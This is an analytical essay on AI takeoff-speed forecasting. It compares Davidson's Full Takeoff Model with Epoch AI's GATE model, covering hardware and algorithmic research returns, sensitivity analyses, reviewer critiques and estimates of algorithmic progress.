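The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's best guess about how well plentiful labour on one task can make up for scarce labour on another.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The gains from AI multiply with those from human investment. If larger budgets double research input and AI doubles it again, the total quadruples. Davidson also assumes that research is slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already do about 40% of those in research.

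The formula for the largest gain goes to infinity as x approaches 100%, but the gain stays finite in the model because some research tasks need machines that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would raise hardware research about 100-fold, compared with about sixfold for world output. In software research, the computing power available for experiments limits the gain in the same way.

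New designs also take time to become chips. The model uses a delay of about a year, an average over improvements that need new factories and those that don't. Building a factory takes two to five years, according to estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report*. After production starts, the new chips take months or years to make up much of the world's computing capacity.

### Eight, twelve and five years

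Davidson estimates takeoff speed in stages, starting with a simple calculation that leaves out AI's help with research. In this calculation, the effective FLOP gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Companies cross 1 OOM fairly quickly by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. The other 3 come from more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which together add about 0.4 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

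| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model without AI automation | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with random inputs | 3 years |

The full model adds bottlenecks and delays that lengthen takeoff to about twelve years. Several involve hardware, including the wait for new chips and the time needed to replace old ones. AI automation then shortens takeoff to about five years. The random simulations have a shorter median takeoff, partly because their median gap is only 3.3 orders of magnitude and partly because in some of them research is much easier to automate than other work.

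The simple calculation roughly shows how much chip progress matters when AI doesn't speed it up. Growth of 0.4 OOMs a year is about 92% in continuous terms. Spending on chips accounts for 22 percentage points and algorithms for 31, which leaves 39 for FLOP per dollar. If FLOP per dollar grew at its earlier rate of 25%, crossing the 3 OOMs would take nine years instead of seven and a half. At the 85% that Davidson's returns imply in the long run, it would take five years, and with no chip progress at all it would take thirteen. The 85% case is too optimistic for most takeoffs, because reaching that rate with human budgets alone would take decades.

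With AI's help, chips can improve even faster than that. The next table gives median doubling times from Davidson's random simulations, with time counted back from the date when AI could automate all cognitive tasks.

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
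| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Between ten and five years before full automation, the growth rate of FLOP per dollar rises only from 22% to 26% a year. It reaches 58% two years before and about 230% one year before. The median takeoff lasts about three years, so nearly all the acceleration happens during takeoff. Davidson calculated each median separately, so a row may not match any single simulation. The model probably overstates how fast world output grows, because it leaves out delays in deploying AI.

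A doubling time of 0.3 years is much shorter than the delay between a design and a finished chip. At that pace, a one-year delay leaves the chips coming out of factories about ten times less efficient than the newest designs. The last and fastest improvements in hardware research may therefore contribute little to the training run that completes automation, though they would matter more afterwards.

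### What a hundredfold increase in research achieves

Davidson's summary describes the 100-fold gain as faster hardware progress. It is better to read it as an increase in research input, because Davidson derives it in the same way as the gain in world output, as the amount of work done in a year. The effect on progress then depends on λ:

immediate speed-up = 100^λ

With GATE's λ of 0.14, chips would improve 1.9 times as fast as before. With 0.7, the value usually attributed to the Full Takeoff Model, they would improve 25 times as fast. With two-thirds, Davidson's rough estimate in the *Takeoff speeds report*, they would improve 22 times as fast.

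AI labour adds researchers directly, so Epoch AI's original exponent for labour, 0.4, is a fairer choice for this comparison than GATE's 0.14, which is too low because it measures the response to money. An exponent of 0.4 gives a speed-up of 6.3.

The next table shows what happens if research input rises 100-fold overnight and stays there. Every row assumes that chips start from 27.5% growth, that the returns to research are 5.2, and that efficiency has no ceiling. The figures come from the research equation alone.

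| | Immediate speed-up | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No increase in research | None | 0.12 OOMs | 0.35 OOMs |
| λ = 0.14 | 1.9 times | 0.23 OOMs | 0.67 OOMs |
| λ = 0.4 | 6.3 times | 0.71 OOMs | 1.90 OOMs |
| λ = 0.7 | 25 times | 2.12 OOMs | 4.30 OOMs |

With λ at 0.7, hardware research alone could cover a 4-OOM gap in less than three years, if factories could produce the new chips without delay. With λ at 0.14 and the same returns, it would cover only a sixth of the gap in three years.

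The ceiling also matters more here. Adding GATE's slowing term to the last row reduces the three-year gain from 4.3 OOMs to 2.5 with 3 OOMs of headroom, 3.1 with 5, and 3.4 with 7. The gains under the lowest and highest ceilings differ by almost 1 OOM, compared with about 0.01 at today's pace of research.

All of this assumes that λ stays the same when research grows 100-fold, which is far outside past experience. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that it probably wouldn't. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements one after another. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test more ideas at once, but at any moment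 the existing tools limit how much research effort is useful.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard equations hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit until now, so past growth rates don't show which case applies.

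Chip research looks especially vulnerable to this problem because an engineer can't measure a new manufacturing process until a factory has run it. AI researchers can share code and results instantly, which Trammell expects to allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Even so, the 25-fold speed-up seems more like an optimistic case than a central estimate.

GATE can't directly simulate this experiment, because its research equation includes spending but not AI labour. Even if an AI engineer cost a thousandth as much as a human one, a dollar of research spending in GATE would achieve no more than before. If research stayed a constant share of output, the world economy would have to grow 100-fold for the research budget to do the same, and chips would then improve only 1.9 times as fast. Raising θ is a poor substitute, because θ is constant throughout a run, so a higher value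 would also speed up hardware progress in the years before AI could help. GATE therefore probably understates how much hardware research can accelerate near full automation.

### When can progress speed itself up?

AI labour depends on the efficiency of both chips and algorithms, so research on either helps research on the other. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) works out when this feedback is enough for progress to keep accelerating.

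A simplified version of their argument holds spending on chips and the number of human researchers constant. AI labour then grows at the combined rate of chips and algorithms. If AI does a share f of the research labour in a field, research input there grows at f times that combined rate. The long-run rule for the returns to research gives:

growth of H = hardware returns × hardware share × combined growth

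growth of algorithmic efficiency = software returns × software share × combined growth

Adding the two lines puts combined growth on both sides. Progress can sustain a constant rate if

(hardware returns × hardware share) + (software returns × software share) = 1

Growth accelerates when this number is above 1, because each round of progress produces more than enough research for the next. Below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding money or researchers.

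The full condition also counts AI's contribution to ordinary production and to research on other technologies, which makes the economy richer and pays for more chips. With the values that Davidson and colleagues chose, it is roughly:

0.5 × share of other research + share of goods production + share of software research + 5 × share of hardware research > 1

Hardware has a weight of 5 because its historical returns are high. Under this condition, progress accelerates once AI does more than a fifth of the labour in hardware research, even if it does nothing else. With returns of 2, an estimate based on Nvidia's research budget, AI would have to do more than half of that labour.

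Because hardware research has a high weight, automating a small share of it can bring the total above 1. The lowest estimate of software returns in the 2025 slides, from the chess program Stockfish, is 0.825, so fully automating software research would not reach 1 by itself. If AI also did 5% of the work in the other three areas, hardware research would add 0.25 and the other two would add less than 0.08 combined, for a total of about 1.15.

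The later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), has a similar result. In a simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, a point where the equations give infinite growth.

### What hardware returns above 1 mean

Returns above 1 mean that doubling research input eventually more than doubles chip efficiency. Returns have been above 1 for decades without runaway growth because humans did the research. Hardware progress can accelerate itself only when better chips lead to more research labour, and the share of research that AI does matters as much as the returns.

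Nor do high returns guarantee that acceleration will be fast. Suppose AI does all hardware research, the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to H, and algorithms and spending stay constant. The research equation becomes:

growth rate of H = starting growth × (H ÷ starting H)^(λ − φ)

If λ is larger than φ, growth accelerates and becomes infinite after

1 ÷ [(λ − φ) × starting growth] years

With returns of 5.2 and starting growth of 27.5%, that takes about six years if λ is 0.7 and 32 years if λ is 0.14. Each doubling of efficiency takes 32% less time than the last at the higher λ, but only about 8% less at the lower one. Over a takeoff of a few years, the lower-λ case would be hard to tell from ordinary steady progress. These figures assume that AI labour starts at the level of the human labour it replaces. A large initial jump in research would shorten both times.

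Infinite growth is impossible, of course, and the ceiling on hardware efficiency would stop acceleration well before that. GATE's slowing term makes each further improvement harder, so it reduces the returns at any given moment to:

current returns = λ ÷ (φ + 0.43 ÷ OOMs left below the ceiling)

With GATE's default exponents and 5 OOMs of headroom, current returns start at 0.85, so hardware research could not sustain acceleration by itself even if AI did all of it, although λ ÷ φ is 1.8. Lowering φ to restore Davidson's long-run returns of 5.2 raises current returns to 1.2, but they fall below 1 after chips have gained a little over 1 OOM. With λ at 0.7 and the same long-run returns, current returns stay above 1 for about 4.2 OOMs. The ceiling can therefore determine whether the hardware loop accelerates at all, even though it barely affects an early automation date.

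The condition in the 2025 slides leaves out such limits. It also assumes that plentiful AI labour can always make up for a shortage of something else, and that companies replace all their chips at once. The slides acknowledge that they don't address bottlenecks, construction time or the cost of rapid expansion. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, once AI labour has raised hardware research about 100-fold, adding more labour achieves almost nothing until there is more equipment. According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, explosive growth remains possible despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

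Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 65% chance that better chip technology alone would be enough to sustain acceleration. It gives about 50% for software and 80% for chip production, the loop in which AI helps to make more chips. The 65% figure is much lower than returns of 5 would suggest if the simple condition were all that mattered. Combining the loops makes acceleration more likely than any one loop alone, but gains from chip technology and chip production are both delayed until factories are ready.

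### Why an earlier date can mean a slower takeoff

A change that slows takeoff can still bring full automation sooner. Widening the effective FLOP gap does this if the training requirement is fixed. A wider gap means that AI can do 20% of tasks with less effective compute, so it starts to help with research sooner, and more of the progress toward full automation happens with its help.

Suppose the largest training run is 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) short of the training requirement. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and 2.5 times as fast after that, which is about the average speed-up from automation in Davidson's simulations.

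| Effective FLOP gap | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Years until it can do 100% | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 16 | 17.6 | 1.6 years |
| 4 OOMs | 12 | 15.2 | 3.2 years |
| 6 OOMs | 8 | 12.8 | 4.8 years |

In the Full Takeoff Model, widening the gap from 2 to 6 orders of magnitude triples the length of takeoff, yet full automation arrives almost five years earlier. A wider gap also makes the first few percent of tasks easier to automate, so the wake-up and the investment that follows it happen sooner. Davidson concludes that avoiding full automation before 2060 probably requires both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap.

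The trade-off holds only if everything else stays the same. Someone who expects a slow takeoff because AI will be hard to fit into existing workplaces might also expect it to be hard to fit into research laboratories, which would delay full automation too. A lower training requirement brings automation sooner and usually makes takeoff faster. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

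Most hardware assumptions don't produce this trade-off. In the example, making today's chips ten times as efficient brings both milestones forward by two years, so the length of takeoff doesn't change. Higher returns to hardware research shorten takeoff and bring full automation forward. A lower physical limit lengthens takeoff and delays full automation. Most of that effect comes late, when AI has sped up research and chips are approaching the limit quickly.

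Companies that train on a larger share of the world's chips before takeoff reach every milestone sooner, but takeoff is then slower because they have less room left to increase that share. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that in 2022 the largest training run could have grown by 3 to 4 OOMs just by using a larger share, and that only 1 to 2 OOMs of this room will remain by 2030. With Davidson's 4-OOM gap and growth of 0.4 OOMs a year from everything else, takeoff without AI's help lasts five years if 2 OOMs of room remain, and ten years if none does.

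If the gap is 2 orders of magnitude or less and there is at least that much room to scale up training, takeoff could be extremely fast even if chips did not improve. Davidson imagines one large buyer making a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and using the chips for a training run 100 times as large as any before.

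## Which assumptions matter most in the published sensitivity analyses?

The training requirement and the effective FLOP gap most influence takeoff speed in the Full Takeoff Model, according to Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy. The returns to hardware research are not among Davidson's seven most important parameters. But three of the seven affect chip research as well as software research, and a parameter's rank depends heavily on how wide a range Davidson gave it, so the ranking doesn't show that chips hardly matter.

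### Davidson's ranking

The ranking comes from a test in which Davidson moves each parameter from its conservative value (slower takeoff) to its aggressive value (faster takeoff) while holding the others fixed.

| Rank | Parameter | Directly affects chip research? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | No |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | No |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty: how far doubling research effort falls short of doubling progress | Yes |
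| 4 | Returns to software research | No |
| 5 | How much easier research on chips and algorithms is to automate than other work | Yes |
| 6 | How much the tasks that still need people hold research back | Yes |
| 7 | How much training longer running time can replace | No |

The penalty ranked third is another form of the exponent λ, which determines how much chip research speeds up when AI adds a great deal of labour. The list therefore has one of the most uncertain quantities in hardware research near the top, even though it omits hardware returns.

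The summary ranks the parameters by effect but doesn't give the size of each effect, so the seventh parameter could matter nearly as much as the first or only a tenth as much. Epoch AI calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial" and puts more weight on its random simulations.

Later work on software alone uses some of the same parameters. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use four main inputs: the returns to software research, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, the initial speed-up when AI takes over AI research, and the distance to the limits of software. The paper omits hardware returns because it is about software progress, so the omission is not evidence that they are unimportant.

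### Effects on the automation date

Davidson ranks parameters by their effect on takeoff speed, and a ranking by their effect on the automation date could look quite different. The summary gives the effect on the date for several parameters, but not all of them.

| Change | Effect on the date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Median training requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36 | About 10 years earlier |
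| AI speeds up research and economic growth before full automation | About 6 years earlier |
| Longer running time can replace some training | About 5 years earlier |
| Algorithms improve faster than Davidson cautiously assumes | 2 to 5 years earlier |
| Spending on the largest training run grows faster than in Cotra's framework | About 2 years earlier |

These figures can't be strictly ranked, because Davidson obtained them in different ways. The top row compares two sets of random simulations, while the rows on AI's help with research and on spending account for differences between the model's dates and Cotra's. But the table shows that the option to allow longer running time, last on the list for takeoff speed, can shift the date by years. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer thought the results were so sensitive to this option that Davidson should switch it on by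 default.

The summary gives no comparable figure for hardware returns, but one can be estimated roughly. Raising the returns from 4.3 to 7.1, the range of Davidson's historical estimates, means that ten years after the wake-up, chips are about ten times as efficient as they would otherwise be. In the random simulations, changing the training requirement by 5 orders of magnitude shifts the automation date by 9.6 years, or 1.9 years per order of magnitude. At that rate, the higher hardware returns would bring automation forward by about two years.

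Raising chip efficiency by one order of magnitude (OOM) changes the modeled date about as much as lowering the training requirement by one OOM, because either shrinks the gap between the largest training run and the requirement tenfold. The training requirement ranks first largely because estimates of it differ by many OOMs, while the historical estimates of hardware returns lead to a difference of only about one OOM in chip efficiency.

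Davidson also tested a physical limit on chips in the *Takeoff speeds report* and found that it barely changes the results if it is at or above 10^25 FLOP per dollar. Davidson counts the operations chips can perform in a year, so this figure is comparable with GATE's hardware efficiency. A limit of 10^25 equals the highest ceiling GATE allows and is 100 times GATE's default. The finding therefore doesn't cover most of GATE's range, where a lower ceiling could matter once AI has sped up chip research.

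### Ten thousand random simulations

Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis varies all the parameters at once, drawing their values at random. For most parameters, half of the 10,000 draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4.

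The conservative and aggressive values are hard limits in these published runs, whereas the online model treats them as 5th and 95th percentiles. If the settings for hardware returns were 4.3, 5.2 and 7.1, for example, half of the simulations would use returns between 4.3 and 5.2, and none would use the value of 2 that Nvidia's research budget suggests.

Davidson set the training requirement by taking Cotra's distribution for transformative AI and raising it by one order of magnitude, because automating every cognitive task is harder. Davidson also lowered the probability that training needs more computation than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

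The draws are correlated. Davidson assumed a strong correlation between the growth of investment in different areas, so a simulation with fast-growing chip research usually has fast-growing software research too. Davidson also assumed a medium correlation between high training requirements and wide gaps, and another between low requirements and fast investment growth, since budgets that start lower can grow more quickly. Davidson suspects that these correlations are too strong and exaggerate the extreme results. The hard limits on each parameter have the opposite effect.

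Some combinations of parameter values imply that AI could already do far more than it could when Davidson wrote the report. If a draw implies that AI can readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, the program keeps the training requirement and draws the other parameters again. This filter lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

A short calculation shows why. The model sets the distance from 1% to 20% automation at half the gap from 20% to 100%, so going from 1% to 100% takes one and a half gaps. The largest training run in Davidson's notes used about 10^24.5 FLOP. To keep the 1% point above that level, the gap must satisfy roughly:

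gap < (OOMs in the training requirement − 24.5) ÷ 1.5

If training requires 10^36 FLOP, the gap can be up to 7.7 orders of magnitude, nearly the top of Davidson's range of 1 to 8. The maximum falls to 4.3 at 10^31 FLOP and to 3 at 10^29. Low training requirements therefore come with narrow gaps in these simulations, whatever correlation Davidson chose. This is one reason low requirements lead to such fast takeoffs.

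Davidson ran the analysis twice, once with a median training requirement of about 10^36 FLOP and once with about 10^31.

| Percentile | Automation date, 10^36 | Automation date, 10^31 | Takeoff, 10^36 | Takeoff, 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
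| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

The lower requirement brings the median date forward by almost ten years, the 10th percentile by less than three years, and the 80th percentile by 26 years. Late dates move more because they come from simulations in which effective compute grows slowly, so each order of magnitude takes longer to gain.

The takeoff figures cover only simulations that reach full automation by 2100. With the higher requirement, that restriction excludes at least a tenth of the runs, probably including many in which research was unusually unproductive. Parameters that can prevent full automation may therefore look less important for takeoff speed than they are.

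There are enough simulations that chance has little effect on the medians. Based on the spread of dates in the table, the random error in the median of 2043.3 is probably between two and five months, which is too small to explain the median of 2045 in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. The two analyses probably used different inputs or versions of the model. Such differences can shift the result about as much as varying hardware returns across their whole historical range.

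### What changing one parameter at a time misses

The result of a one-at-a-time test depends on the range tested for each parameter as well as on how strongly the model responds to that parameter. Davidson's range for hardware returns, 4.3 to 7.1, changes chip efficiency by 1.0 OOMs over the ten years after the wake-up. Extending the range down to 2, the value implied by Nvidia's budget, would increase that change to almost 1.9 OOMs. The effect on the date would nearly double, and hardware returns might well move up the ranking.

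The ranges for the top parameters are also debatable. Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs for the gap combines several kinds of weak evidence. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about 2 OOMs, while the improvement between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests about 5. The gap could be more than 5 if some tasks require AI to train on much longer pieces of work than others.

The reviewer objects to averaging these figures because several of them measure differences within one area of ability, while the gap concerns the difference between the easiest and hardest tasks in the whole economy. The reviewer thinks some of the estimates are lower bounds and would give more weight to the larger ones. A range of 4 to 8 orders of magnitude, for instance, would be little more than half as wide as Davidson's. With a range that narrow, the gap could drop in the ranking, even though the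 reviewer thinks it is probably the model's most important input.

Some tests that change one assumption at a time also produce impossible scenarios. If the training requirement falls to 10^29 FLOP while the gap stays at 4 OOMs, AI reaches the 1% point at about 10^23 FLOP, well below the size of training runs companies had already done. The random simulations exclude such cases, but a test that holds the gap fixed does not.

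Testing one parameter at a time doesn't show what happens when several change together. With GATE's default exponents, raising only the growth of hardware research spending from 8% to 35% a year brings an automation date ten years away forward by less than three months. But a world that spends that much more on chip research would probably also spend more on software research and on the chips themselves. These usually rise together in Davidson's simulations, and the combined effect could be far larger.

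The size of an effect can also depend on the other parameters. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* gives the length of takeoff in five scenarios, with and without the speed-up from AI automation. The labels "short", "medium" and "long" refer to how soon full automation arrives.

| Scenario | Takeoff with AI automation | Takeoff without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 4.5-fold |
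| Medium, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years | 2.8-fold |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years | 4.1-fold |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 2.3-fold |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years | 1.7-fold |

Davidson sums this up as a speed-up of about 2.5 times. In years, the reduction ranges from half a year to 48, so testing only the medium best-guess scenario, where it is nine years, would give a poor idea of the others. The effect of hardware returns probably also varies by scenario, and is larger when AI does much of the chip research and when takeoff is long enough for factories to produce the new designs.

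In the medium scenarios, varying the parameters together changes the length of takeoff 68-fold, from 0.4 years with aggressive values to 27 years with conservative ones.

### What a variance-based test would add

The reviewer recommends measuring each parameter's effect averaged over many possible values of the others, and doing the same for pairs of parameters. A variance-based sensitivity test does this. It divides the spread in the results into shares that belong to single parameters and shares that arise only from their interaction. For a parameter X and the automation date, the calculation is:

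share due to X alone = variance of the average date at each value of X ÷ total variance of the date

The share is 0 if the average date is the same at every value of X, and 1 if X determines the date completely.

As a toy example, suppose the years until automation equal the distance to the training requirement, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), divided by the yearly growth of effective compute. Better algorithms and higher spending add 0.6 OOMs a year, and better chips add either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. The distance also has two equally likely values.

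| Possible distances | Share due to distance | Share due to chips | Share due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 11 OOMs | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 7 or 9 OOMs | 50% | 50% | Less than 1% |

The chip assumptions are the same in both rows. They account for 10% of the uncertainty in the first row and half in the second only because the distance is less uncertain in the second. If researchers learned much more about the training requirement, hardware assumptions would account for a larger share of the uncertainty, even without new evidence about hardware.

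Even when the interaction share is small, one assumption can change the effect of another enough to matter. Faster chip progress brings the modeled date forward by 1.6 years if the distance is 5 OOMs and by 3.5 years if it is 11 OOMs.

Davidson could run a first version of this test on the existing 10,000 simulations by sorting them by hardware returns into twenty groups of 500 and comparing the groups' average results. This would show how strongly the results vary with hardware returns. But the inputs are correlated, so part of any difference would come from other parameters that tend to move with hardware returns. The reviewer also asks for the correlation between each parameter and the results across all simulations, and points out that this would measure association rather than cause.

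Separating cause from association would require new simulations. These could treat correlated parameters, such as the growth rates of different kinds of investment, as a single group and measure the group's effect. Alternatively, they could draw all the parameters independently, though some of the resulting combinations would be implausible.

A variance-based test is hard to apply to the automation date because at least a tenth of the simulations with the higher training requirement have no automation date before 2100, and the variance would depend on what date the analyst assigned to them. It might be more useful to measure how much each assumption changes the probability of full automation by 2040 or 2050.

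### Assumptions outside the parameter ranges

Varying a model's parameters cannot show whether its equations are right. The Full Takeoff Model, for example, multiplies physical computation by algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. A reviewer, however, thinks that better algorithms help large runs more.

The main evidence comes from comparing two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. In the scaling study the reviewer cites, the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. When a transformer's computation increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase about fifteenfold to match it. The reviewer extends this trend from training runs of 10^24 FLOP to runs of 10^36 and estimates that the usual method could understate the benefit of one such design change by a factor of about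 150.

If this is right, better chips add more effective compute than the model assumes. After one change of this kind, each OOM of physical computation would count as 1.18 OOMs of effective compute, as measured with the older design. Differences between hardware assumptions would also grow by 18%. However, the estimate extends one comparison across 12 OOMs, so it is better evidence that the model may have a weakness than of how large that weakness is.

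Davidson partly allows for such errors by adjusting the Monte Carlo results by judgement. The adjustments add about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which Davidson gives about a 6% chance. They also make takeoff about 30% longer in general, because companies need time to deploy AI, reassign workers and gather data. The median stays at about three years, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widens from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years.

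The reviewer also suggests testing the model against real events, either by starting it in 2012 and seeing how well it predicts the next ten years, or by picking out surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. A run from 2012 would be a weak test because Davidson chose some parameters to fit the recent past, but it could still expose a serious error in the hardware equations.

### GATE's reviews and numerical reliability

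The GATE paper gives ranges for its settings but does not rank the settings by importance. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review published by Epoch AI, Greenblatt writes that the model includes many factors and that it is unclear how much each one matters. For example, he asks whether including the computation used to run AI changes the results.

Greenblatt also found GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median expectation for takeoff. Greenblatt suspected that changing the settings couldn't fix this, because the model doesn't seem to capture how faster and more capable AI would speed up research. If so, a ranking of GATE's settings would leave out one of the main points of disagreement. Greenblatt spent only about three hours on the review and skipped some sections, so some of these doubts may come from missing an explanation in the paper.

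The economist Ben Golub's review, also published by Epoch AI, is more favourable but raises similar questions. GATE uses a constant, ρ, for how well plentiful output on some tasks can make up for scarce output on others. Golub expects the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves, and thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changes over time or differs across the economy. Varying ρ between simulations wouldn't test this, because ρ would still be constant within each one.

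Golub also asks how the conclusions would change if improvements in computing followed an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. This question is directly relevant to hardware, where how progress slows can matter more than the final limit. Golub's other suggestions include testing taxes and subsidies on AI investment, which could change the dates substantially because the model depends so heavily on the planner's choices.

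GATE sometimes fails to find the planner's best plan, which is a particular problem when ranking its settings. Epoch AI warns in its guide that these failures make predictions unreliable for some parameter ranges. Sensitivity tests often use the extremes of each range, so an apparent effect of a very low λ, for example, might come partly from a failed search. Greenblatt reports that one simulation never finished, and Golub found the online graphs too jagged.

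Before testing a hardware assumption, a user could run the default case several times with tiny changes, such as a φ of 0.077 instead of 0.0769. If the date or path of automation varies noticeably between these runs, the variation roughly measures the numerical error. A change in a hardware setting would have to shift the results by clearly more than this to count as a real effect.

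## Why does algorithmic progress often matter more than hardware, and when does it not?

Assumptions about algorithms often change the models' results more than assumptions about hardware do, even though research yields larger gains in hardware. Davidson estimates that each doubling of research input eventually yields about 5.2 doublings of chip efficiency but only 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. In GATE, algorithms matter more mainly because they start out improving two and a half times as fast as chips, and many simulations end before the higher returns to hardware research can make up the difference. Algorithms have no such head start in the Full Takeoff Model, where they matter more because of delays in chip production and the way AI speeds up research. Hardware matters more when algorithms reach a limit early, or when budgets stop growing long before full automation.

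### A fast start against high returns

GATE's research equations for chips and algorithms differ mainly in starting growth and in the difficulty exponent φ, which is 0.0769 for chips and 0.32 for algorithms. The next table applies the closed-form solution used earlier for hardware to both equations. It omits ceilings and uses Davidson's growth rates for research after the wake-up, which are 17% a year for hardware and 25% for software.

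| | Chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 27.5% | 70% |
| Growth after 10 years | 28% | 27% |
| Long-run growth | 31% | 11% |
| Gain after 10 years | 1.21 OOMs | 1.77 OOMs |
| Gain after 20 years | 2.44 OOMs | 2.73 OOMs |
| Gain after 30 years | 3.70 OOMs | 3.47 OOMs |

Algorithmic progress slows quickly because each improvement makes the next one much harder. After a little more than nine years, chips are improving faster than algorithms, but their total gain takes about 26 years to overtake that of algorithms. A simulation that reaches full automation within a decade or two therefore gets more of its progress from algorithms. The faster growth of software budgets explains little of this, since algorithms would still gain 1.71 orders of magnitude in ten years if those budgets grew at 17% instead of 25%.

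Algorithmic research is also much cheaper to speed up. In GATE, Epoch AI sets initial spending on it at $5 billion a year, based on a guess of 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each, compared with $100 billion for hardware research. At those starting levels, an extra $1 billion a year raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1.8 percentage points, but raises the growth rate of chip efficiency by only 0.04 points. GATE's planner can therefore improve algorithms a lot early on for very little money.

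### How fast are chips and algorithms improving now?

GATE's 70% is a continuous rate, so algorithmic efficiency doubles every year. Its 27.5% for hardware is close to an older Epoch AI estimate, published when it introduced its hardware database, that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year.

Performance per dollar has grown faster since 2023, at 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, according to Epoch AI. Even the low end is above GATE's default. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend fitted to one such cycle could easily be too high or too low for the next decade.

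Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. Anson Ho's Epoch AI article *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects published estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is that the training computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. GATE's default, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every year, is at the bottom of that interval.

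Lower figures come from a contest to train a small language model, about the size of the 2019 model GPT-2 Small, to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the contest's records to estimate progress from 2019 to 2026. With the training data and model size held constant, efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year. Including better data and better use of data raises this to about 2.2-fold, although the data part relies on uncertain information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. Some of the contest's techniques probably don't work on larger models, and its results can't include improvements that only help at large scale.

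*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running AI models at a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the paper attributes about a threefold annual drop to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 article, notes that this is close to an Epoch AI estimate that training requirements halve every eight months and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because reducing the cost of running a model is different from reducing the cost of training one.

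MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate here, about sixtyfold a year. This is the rate at which developers reduce the computation needed to match an existing capability.

| Estimate for algorithms | Yearly gain | Continuous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's base case | 1.3-fold | 28% |
| Small-model contest, fixed data | 1.6-fold | 48% |
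| GATE's default | 2-fold | 70% |
| Small-model contest, with better data | 2.2-fold | 79% |
| Running costs of open models | 3-fold | 110% |
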